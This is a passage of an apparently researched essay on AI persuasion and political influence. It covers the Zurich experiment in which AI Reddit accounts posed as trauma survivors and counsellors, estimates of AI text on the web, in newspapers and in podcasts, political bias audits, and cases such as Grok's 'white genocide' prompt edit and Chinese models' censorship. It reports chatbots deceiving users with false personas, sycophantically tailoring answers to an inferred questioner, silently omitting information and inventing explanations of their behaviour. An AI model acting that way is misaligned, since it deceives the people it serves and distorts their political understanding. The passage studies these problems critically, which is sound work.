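Many of the accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a planned prompt that told the models not to lie about facts but let them "make up a persona" and describe past experiences.

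After the experiment became public, moderators released the accounts' comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, using a language model to label the tactics in each. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. These claims were false because no person wrote the comments. About 65% appealed to personal experience, 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person.

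Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts claimed authority more often and were more adversarial than human members. Their figures for human comments come from earlier research on the forum, not from the same discussions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They show that the accounts relied heavily on false identities, but they did not examine which comments earned deltas, so they cannot tell whether those identities persuaded anyone.

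### Why the Reddit results are weak evidence

The researchers randomly assigned posts to different types of AI reply, but not to AI or human replies, so the comparison with ordinary members is not randomised. If 30 people answer a post and its writer awards one delta, the average success rate is about 3%, however good the best comment was. Each AI reply had been selected from 16 drafts, while the human average included hasty and late comments. The researchers report that adjusting for the time of posting did not change their conclusions. They also compared the AI accounts with members who had already earned many deltas, and the personalised replies did better than 98% of them. That comparison is fairer, but those members had chosen which posts to answer, and their results came from the previous year.

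Another problem is that the researchers excluded posts whose writers later deleted them, leaving 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies had annoyed them, this removed mostly failed attempts to persuade. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7%, which is about half the average rate among the posts the researchers analysed but still higher than the human rate.

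People also award deltas publicly, in a forum where they have asked others to change their minds. A delta does not show how far an opinion moved, whether the change lasted, or whether someone who had not asked for an argument would have responded the same way. The comparison between personalised and generic replies is more trustworthy because the researchers did randomise it. Their rates of 18% and 17% are consistent with the earlier evidence that tailoring adds little, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

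Other researchers will probably never be able to check the full results. The summary was written while the experiment was still running, and the University of Zurich told 404 Media that it would not publish the findings (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it ended, and the moderators told members in April. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* argues that the researchers went beyond the values-based arguments the ethics board originally approved.

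The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed. According to the researchers, no forum member suggested during those months that AI had written the comments. But the researchers had no reliable way to identify AI accounts either. Jaidka and Ahmed report that members asked how the team could know that the accounts its AI argued with belonged to people.

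## Measurements of AI text, AI-influenced speech and political use

The Zurich researchers could not be sure which accounts on the forum belonged to people, and nobody can reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a particular comment. Estimating the share of AI text across millions of pages is easier, because researchers who know a detector's error rate can correct for it. Such estimates are relevant to substitution because they measure how much published text came at least partly from a machine, though they do not show why someone had it written.

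### Why a raw count misleads

A detector is a program that guesses whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing, and others measure how predictable the words are. Both kinds flag some human text by mistake and miss some AI text.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how often their main detector mistook human writing for AI text and how often it missed AI text. They ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when there was almost no AI text online, so nearly every flag was a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of pages that were only in English and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On a labelled collection of AI-written English texts, it caught about 72%.

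Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 English pages and 200 of 1,000 bilingual pages. With those error rates, the detector would give these results:

| | English only | Bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Pages AI wrote | 300 | 200 |
| AI pages flagged (72%) | 216 | 144 |
| Human pages flagged by mistake | 32 | 228 |
| Total flagged | 248 | 372 |

Counting flags would put the AI-written share at 25% for the English pages and 37% for the bilingual ones. The first figure is too low and the second is nearly double the true share, so AI actually wrote a larger share of the English pages. People wrote about three in five of the flagged bilingual pages.

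Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can calculate the true share of AI pages from the share it flags. If *p* is the true share in the bilingual group, the detector flags 0.72*p* + 0.285(1 − *p*) of the group. Setting this equal to 0.372 gives *p* = (0.372 − 0.285) ÷ (0.72 − 0.285) = 0.2, which is the correct 20%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation that also allows for uncertainty in the error rates. They estimate the AI share separately for pages that are alike in language, length, type of web address and how well linked their site is, then weight each group by its share of the web.

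The correction works for groups of pages but cannot identify which pages were flagged by mistake. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a detector's score cannot prove whether the denial is true.

### One web page in four

Visokay and colleagues applied their method to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers also use to train language models. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

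Their stated margin of error is less than a point either way, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. They could measure false alarms on real web pages from before 2022, but they had no labelled AI pages from the web to measure misses. They had to assume that the detector misses AI text on the web about as often as it does in test collections, and that this rate has changed at most once since 2022. If the detector catches newer models' writing more easily than older models', some of the recent acceleration is an artefact. A second detector was meant to independently check pages with English text, but the researchers estimated that it flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so the result depends mostly on the first detector. These problems cast more doubt on the exact figure than on the steep rise.

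The 24% also includes pages that people wrote and then had a chatbot edit, so it is not the share of the web that machines wrote by themselves.

Most of the growth in AI text came from sites that few others link to. The two least-linked groups of sites hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since the end of 2021. Sites in these groups include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. In the least-linked group, 27.5% of pages contain AI text, compared with 11.6% in the best-linked group, which includes the European Union, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The share is 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on American government and university ones.

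The share of web pages with AI text is a poor guide to the share of people's reading that comes from AI. A dog walker's home page written by ChatGPT, for example, will have few readers and won't influence their politics. Common Crawl also leaves out apps, pages behind a login and most of the large social platforms, and Visokay and colleagues excluded texts shorter than about 80 words. These exclusions omit much political argument.

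Pages that no human reads can still have an influence because developers train new models on them. Visokay and colleagues suggest that future models could write less like people and more like earlier models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes a similar loop for beliefs, where a model learns from opinions it has helped to shape. The growth of AI text makes such a loop more plausible, but developers can filter their training data, so the number of AI-written pages does not show how much AI text ends up in that data.

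### Newspapers and Reddit

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

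Pangram's maker took part in the study, so outside evidence of the detector's accuracy is important. An independent test found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, about 140 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. Visokay and colleagues also ran a later version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. False alarms therefore probably explain little of the 9%. A bigger limitation is that nobody can tell how much AI contributed to the mixed articles. It might have translated a quotation or written half the text.

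Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. AI use was most common in weather reports and less common in articles about war (4.3%) or crime (5.2%), where slanted wording could do more political harm.

Opinion pages are an exception to the low figures for large papers. In the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Senators, governors and chief executives are among those with bylines on flagged pieces. Senators have long had aides who write for them, so AI may have replaced an aide's words rather than the senator's, even though it looks like substitution to readers who want to know what the senator thinks. The change could still matter, because senators with different aides may use the same few chatbots.

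The newspaper and web results seem to conflict on whether AI text is more common in English. Pangram flagged 31% of newspaper articles in other languages and 8% of those in English, whereas Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English. The studies cover different populations. Most of the non-English newspaper articles came from Spanish-language outlets in the United States, which may use AI to translate, while the web pages came from all over the world. The web estimate is also less reliable outside English, because the detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages.

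The evidence from social media is older. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 9 million longer comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024 and found little AI text overall. The highest monthly share in any community was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers. The share peaked at 6.3% in a science forum and 1.3% in r/politics. Communities devoted to discussion had the least AI text, perhaps because people go there to express their own views. AI comments generally received about as many votes as human ones.

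La Cava and colleagues counted a comment only if the detector put the probability of AI authorship at 99% or more. This should reduce false alarms but miss more AI text, so they regard their figures as conservative. However, the teenagers' forum had high rates of detected AI text throughout the study period, which began almost a year before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues see teenagers as early adopters, but their detector measures how predictable a text is and may have mistaken copied jokes or song lyrics for AI writing. The results also stop in December 2024 and exclude short comments, so they are of little use for estimating how much of today's political argument on Reddit comes from AI.

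### ChatGPT's words in conversation

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours. They studied speech because a writer can paste in a sentence containing "delve" without ever using the word in conversation, while someone speaking without a script has to think of it. The latest version of their study covers episodes up to April 2026.

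To identify the words, the researchers had several OpenAI models polish human-written texts, such as scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and noted which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list, along with words such as "showcase" and "intricacies". The researchers then collected English-language podcasts and used software trained on human judgements to pick out unscripted conversations, which left 824,634 episodes.

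A word's use can change for many reasons, so the researchers estimated how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT. For each one, they combined other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, so that the combination's popularity followed the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If "delve" later appeared in 1.44% of episodes and the combination predicted 1%, they would estimate that ChatGPT had increased its use by 44%.

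That was their estimate for science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release, although the percentages of episodes in the example are invented. The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, though the education result is less certain. It was 9% in a sample across all subjects, and in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common than expected. The pattern fits an influence that began among people who used ChatGPT early or read a lot of text written with it.

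Words other than "delve" were also affected. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so, while only two clearly declined. The researchers found no such change when they repeated the analysis with dates well before ChatGPT's release.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. It then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. By then, many people recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it, which would mean that people resist this kind of influence once they notice it. However, OpenAI's newer models also no longer overused the word, so speakers may still have been imitating the models.

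Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, chosen at random for each person, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

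The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's choice of words without their noticing, at least for a few minutes. The effect was about as large as the one people have on each other in studies of human conversation. The main difference is that many more people talk to the same chatbot than to the same person.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion from a smaller collection, 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts. The collection contained 22.1 million words, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. As a group, the words became moderately more common, while their synonyms showed no clear change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI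 caused the rise or the words were becoming fashionable anyway.

Their doubt is justified, because they chose words that had already become more common in writing since ChatGPT's release. "Align" was one of the five words whose use clearly increased, but guests on technology podcasts may have said it more because they were discussing how to align AI with human values. Yakura and colleagues handled this problem better by choosing words based on how the models changed a text.

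The changes are also small in absolute terms. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, an increase that could be due to chance. At a normal speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, that is one extra "delve" in roughly 80 hours of conversation.

### From shared words to shared thoughts

Yakura and colleagues worry that more important habits of thought could spread in the same way. A speaker's favourite phrase normally reaches friends and colleagues, but a chatbot's reaches millions of people. They repeat it to others who have never used the chatbot, and developers then train new models on what everyone has written. The broad form of the fear of homogenisation is that this could happen with arguments as well as phrases, leaving a society with a narrower range of ideas and less able to find new ones when the usual ones fail.

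Parts of the argument have good support. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, AI rewriting makes people seem more alike to their readers, and some of ChatGPT's words have probably entered unscripted speech. The weakest part is the inference from similar words to similar thoughts. "Delve", for example, expresses no opinion, so people can use it when arguing for or against immigration.

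Even the claim that people's vocabulary is shrinking lacks evidence. Someone who starts to say "delve" and still says "explore" has a larger vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer, so speakers seem to have gained some words without clearly losing others. Neither podcast study measured the variety of people's opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* came closer to measuring this by studying ChatGPT users' messages, but its results were mixed.

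However, some words carry a political view. A person who says "undocumented immigrants" frames the subject differently from one who says "illegal aliens". If a chatbot can get people to say "mug" instead of "cup" without their noticing, a company might be able to spread loaded terms the same way. But people might resist, because they often know which side uses which term. Researchers could test this by repeating the picture game with political vocabulary and measuring people's opinions afterwards. Until they do, word counts are evidence that chatbots influence expression, but only weak evidence that they might influence belief.

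### How often people ask chatbots about politics

Researchers need the companies' own records to study what people ask chatbots in private, because the amount of AI text people publish does not show this. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published in October 2026, describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week.

| Subject | Share of US conversations |
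|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |

The last figure, one conversation in 10,000, is a rough estimate because it is based on at most about 25 conversations in the sample.

The measured share of political use depends heavily on what counts as politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, published in the newsletter freesystems, used Anthropic data from April and May 2026 in which a narrower category, "politics and public record", made up about 0.5% of American conversations, about the same as home furnishing. Of those conversations, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later, which suggests that people use Claude more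 for politics when they have a vote to cast.

The general election had a much larger effect. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the October analysis.

Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. Anthropic reported the same pattern in the week of the 2024 election, when people asked Claude to analyse or explain something in about two-thirds of election-related conversations. But in contests that get less attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. Voters often know little about these contests, so they may be easier to sway, like the shoppers choosing among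 unfamiliar books.

A chatbot could also steer people who ask only for information. If someone asks where two candidates stand on housing, it could leave out one candidate's best points, much as the bookselling chatbot did with rival books, without recommending either candidate.

The low percentages may also understate how many people use chatbots for politics, because they are shares of conversations rather than of people. If 1,000 people each had 200 conversations with a chatbot during an election season and asked about the election in one of them, only 0.5% of the conversations would concern the election, even though every user had asked about it. Similarly, the covert chatbot in the eight-week trial mentioned basic income in few conversations but to most of its users.

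### What the logs leave out

Anthropic's records cover only people who use Claude. Those people may differ from users of ChatGPT or Grok in age, work and politics, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots in general. The company also has an interest in the results, since it would look bad if many voters were letting its product choose for them.

The method has its own weaknesses, which Anthropic describes in an account of a pilot project with outside researchers. To protect users' privacy, no researcher reads the conversations. Claude answers a question about each one, such as what kind of guidance the person wants, and researchers see only the resulting categories and percentages. If a question is badly worded, Claude can put conversations in the wrong category, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can check the originals. The outside researchers first tested their questions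 on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

One of those outside groups, from Stanford University, studied how people work with Claude. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. They usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. In the British writing experiment, people edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, but those were short political statements that the AI had based on people's own views, whereas the Stanford group studied many kinds of work. The Stanford finding also relies on Claude's judgment of whether people had adapted its output, based on conversations that don't show what they did with the text afterward, such as pasting it into an email.

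Surveys can reach users of any chatbot, but pollsters rarely ask whether people use chatbots for politics. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to the surveys that freesystems cites.

Three Pew Research Center surveys cited by Russell and colleagues provide evidence about trust. In one, 49% of Americans who get news directly from AI assistants said they had come across inaccurate information. In another, 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. In the third, 76% thought it important to know whether AI had generated a text.

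This wariness may offer little protection. Newspapers seldom disclose their use of AI, so readers cannot tell which articles to discount. Disclosure may not be enough either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal quarrels, advice influenced people just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

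## Audits of chatbots' political answers and documented cases of steering

Someone who asks a chatbot about politics sees a single answer and has nothing to compare it with. Audits provide a comparison, but their results can depend on which questions and chatbots researchers choose and how they score the answers.

### What can go wrong in an audit

Many audits use questionnaires designed for people, such as the Political Compass Test, which asks whether they agree or disagree with statements on economic and social issues. The chatbot has to pick an option, and its choices place it somewhere between left and right. But few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) criticises such tests for covering only a small part of everyday use. A chatbot that picks "agree" on a statement about abortion when it has to choose an option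 might set out both sides if a user asked it about abortion.

The wording of a question can also affect a chatbot's answer. OpenAI's own test includes five differently worded questions on each topic. One question about the Mexican border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Another begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. A chatbot may answer the first question evenly but echo the anger in the second.

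Audits also need a standard for what counts as a neutral answer. If supporters of one party are more likely to believe the false claim that a vaccine causes infertility, a chatbot that corrects them will seem to favour the other party, while one that gives the claim and its rebuttal equal space will be balanced but misleading. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for such a standard by measuring how far one model's answers differ from those of other models. This method can identify a model that differs from the rest, but it cannot detect a slant that all the models share. Its results also depend on the comparison models, which were mostly Western.

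### Left by default, right on request

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model answered most questions more like the Democrats who had taken the surveys than like the Republicans. The researchers then took the 500 questions that divide the parties most and added a sentence about who was asking.

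| Who the researchers said was asking | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | About the same |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the questioner, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure sycophancy, because the models assume an academic is asking and tailor their answers to suit.

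The change in answers is strong evidence that no single score can describe how a chatbot treats everyone. The explanation for the default lean is less certain, because a model that leans left may simply predict that other people want the answer it would give anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative. But that would happen whenever all the models ended up in roughly the same place, and only six were tested.

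A conservative who never mentions politics will probably get answers with the chatbot's default political lean, but the chatbot may simply agree with a conservative who does, and that agreement is less likely to shift average opinion.

### Ratings by users and tests by developers

Researchers can avoid forced choices by asking people to judge ordinary answers. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had 10,007 Americans rate their slant. People saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.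 A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans.

Because the parties agree, these ratings are hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. They still measure perception, and people can see a slant in a fact that suits one side.

Developers run their own tests, such as Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for essays in favour of the Democrats' and the Republicans' healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether a model had given both sides equally thorough and well-supported help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

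A company grading its competitors with its own model has a conflict of interest, but GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time. A bigger problem is that Claude ran with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, whereas Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one. Models also score well for helping both sides equally, so one that wrote equally misleading propaganda for both parties could do well. A model could also pass and still lean left when someone asks a neutral question, so these high scores do not contradict the users' ratings.

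OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors in a test graded by GPT-5. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test left out web search, where a chatbot's choice of sources could introduce a slant.

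OpenAI found that angry liberal questions made its models less objective than angry conservative ones did, while Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative user shifted models' answers more than a liberal user did. These results are compatible, because a model that already leans left may readily echo an angry liberal but have little room to move further left on a questionnaire.

Politics also influences what developers test for. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies faced new procurement rules from the Trump administration and that complaints of bias could become a serious business risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic was fitting Claude to current political demands, for instance by training it to respect traditional values. Anthropic says it has used such training since early 2024, before Trump returned to office,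 which weakens the criticism but does not refute it. *AI’s Political Architecture*, from Hall's newsletter, warns that without better ways to measure bias, technology executives decide the models' political direction.

### What a case of steering has to show

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers lean politically, but not that anyone intended them to. Showing that someone steered public opinion would require evidence that they meant to, that the AI's output changed, that people saw the changed output, and that it changed their beliefs. The evidence in the known cases is very uneven.

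| Case | Intent | Change in output | People reached | Beliefs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Deliberate edit, motive unknown | Documented | Replies to dozens of posts, readers uncounted | No evidence |
| Chinese content rules | Documented | Documented, but the link to the rules is an inference | Uncounted | No evidence |
| State media in training data | None known | Documented | Uncounted | No evidence |
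| Campaigns courting chatbots | Documented | No evidence | Uncounted | No evidence |
| Covert accounts using ChatGPT | Documented | Documented | Mostly few | No evidence |

### Owners: the Grok cases

The clearest case of steering from inside a company is the edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025. xAI later said in a statement, which appears in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), that someone made the edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and that it directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". For several hours, Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide", the false claim that South Africa's white minority is the victim of a genocide, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the account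 replied to dozens of posts this way.

xAI said that the edit broke its policies and that someone had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had himself accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide against white people, as an AFP report on SpaceDaily recalls. That gives people a reason to suspect him, but it is not evidence that he ordered the edit. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. Chatbots often invent explanations for their behaviour, so xAI's admission is much better evidence than Grok's reply.

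xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). That edit had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Users would find such an instruction harder to notice, because it removes information from relevant answers instead of adding a strange subject to irrelevant ones.

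In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company then removed the instruction. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall explains that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. An owner who deliberately changes a chatbot's politics can therefore get unintended results.

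The dispute spread to reference works in October 2025, when xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok that Musk promotes as an alternative to Wikipedia. Critics accuse it of favouring Musk's views. Outsiders can check its articles because every reader sees the same page, but they cannot check Grok's private conversations. Even a good audit offers limited protection against an owner. Grok 4's score of 96% on Anthropic's test applies only to the version tested, and xAI can change the system prompt at any time.

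### Governments: silence and replacement

China's government openly requires AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused less than 3% of the time.

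Deliberate filtering is the most likely explanation for the Chinese models' refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that they did not establish a causal link to the rules. If the models simply knew less about banned subjects because censors had removed those subjects from the Chinese web, the language of the question should matter a great deal. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Weak technology cannot explain the pattern either, because the Chinese models refused far less on 30 less sensitive topics.

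Some answers were worse than a refusal because they gave users no sign that information was missing or wrong. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and emphasised that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

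Chatbots may increasingly omit sensitive material instead of refusing to answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found this shift in models that interpret images, so an audit that counts only refusals would wrongly show less censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, comparing the model's visible reasoning with its final answers to find omissions. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

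Censorship can also be mistaken for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence operations, so a refusal normally counts in a model's favour. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those involving criticisms of China that appear in mainstream reporting. The provider's filter on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, blocked 55 of 200 such requests.

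These filters can affect people who have no interest in politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its maker's service, including six about Nintendo, but answered all 20 through another provider. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* found that DeepSeek-R1's unusual answers about China disappeared when the model ran on Amazon's cloud service. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's censorship carried over to other models trained on its outputs. The control therefore probably lies partly in filters around the model and partly in the model itself.

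Nobody has measured how a chatbot's silence about an event affects users' beliefs. The usual persuasion experiments would be a poor way to do it, because the main effect may be that people never learn of the event and so have no opinion about it to change.

American officials have also put pressure on AI companies. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Missouri's attorney general challenged companies over their chatbots' unflattering answers about the president. Two legal experts told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. The pressure is public, but there is no evidence that it changed any chatbot's answers.

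### Text written for the web, absorbed by models

A government can also influence chatbots it does not regulate. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large open collection of Chinese-language training text for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of this material in the collection.

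To test whether state-scripted text affects a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on different kinds of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases, where 50% would mean no change. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese, the original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy.

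Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models this way, so Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers in one language, without knowing which answer came from which prompt. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but showed no preference when the questions were not about China. In a comparison of 37 countries, models' answers also tended to be more favourable to a government in the local language if the country had less press freedom. This result is a correlation, and Chinese text that the state did not influence may also be more favourable to China. The training experiment makes state influence the better explanation, although commercial models are much larger and are trained differently.

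Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional, because governments were writing for human readers. Governments now have a reason to do it on purpose, because it works. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network may already be trying. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its little-visited sites are meant for AI training programs, but that inference does not show that any chatbot's answers changed. The experiment with Llama suggests that a few thousand consistent articles could have an effect, but the model was trained on those articles in a concentrated dose after its original training. The same articles might have much less effect if they were scattered among billions of other documents, though they might have more on an obscure subject about which little else has been written.

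### Campaigns that court chatbots

Election campaigns have begun to care about chatbots' answers because voters use them to decide how to vote. *The New Republic* recounts a *New York Times* story from July 2026 about a Californian who uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates fitted his values. Claude helped him narrow the governor's race to two Democrats, and he finished the ballot in half an hour. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for.

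WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that Run For Something, a progressive group that had endorsed about 400 candidates, built CampSight to show campaigns what chatbots' answers about them include and leave out. Trying to improve those answers is called answer-engine optimisation. The news site NOTUS reports that even AI experts do not know how best to do it, and that company officials say they train their models to resist manipulation.

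Much of this is ordinary publicity. A candidate who publishes a clear page about housing policy helps chatbots answer accurately, but one who sets up ten fake local news sites to praise the same policy is deceiving voters through the chatbot. Both tactics would probably work best in small races, where a chatbot may find only a few sources. So far there is evidence of what campaigns are trying to do, but not of whether they have succeeded.

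### Covert operators and their small audiences

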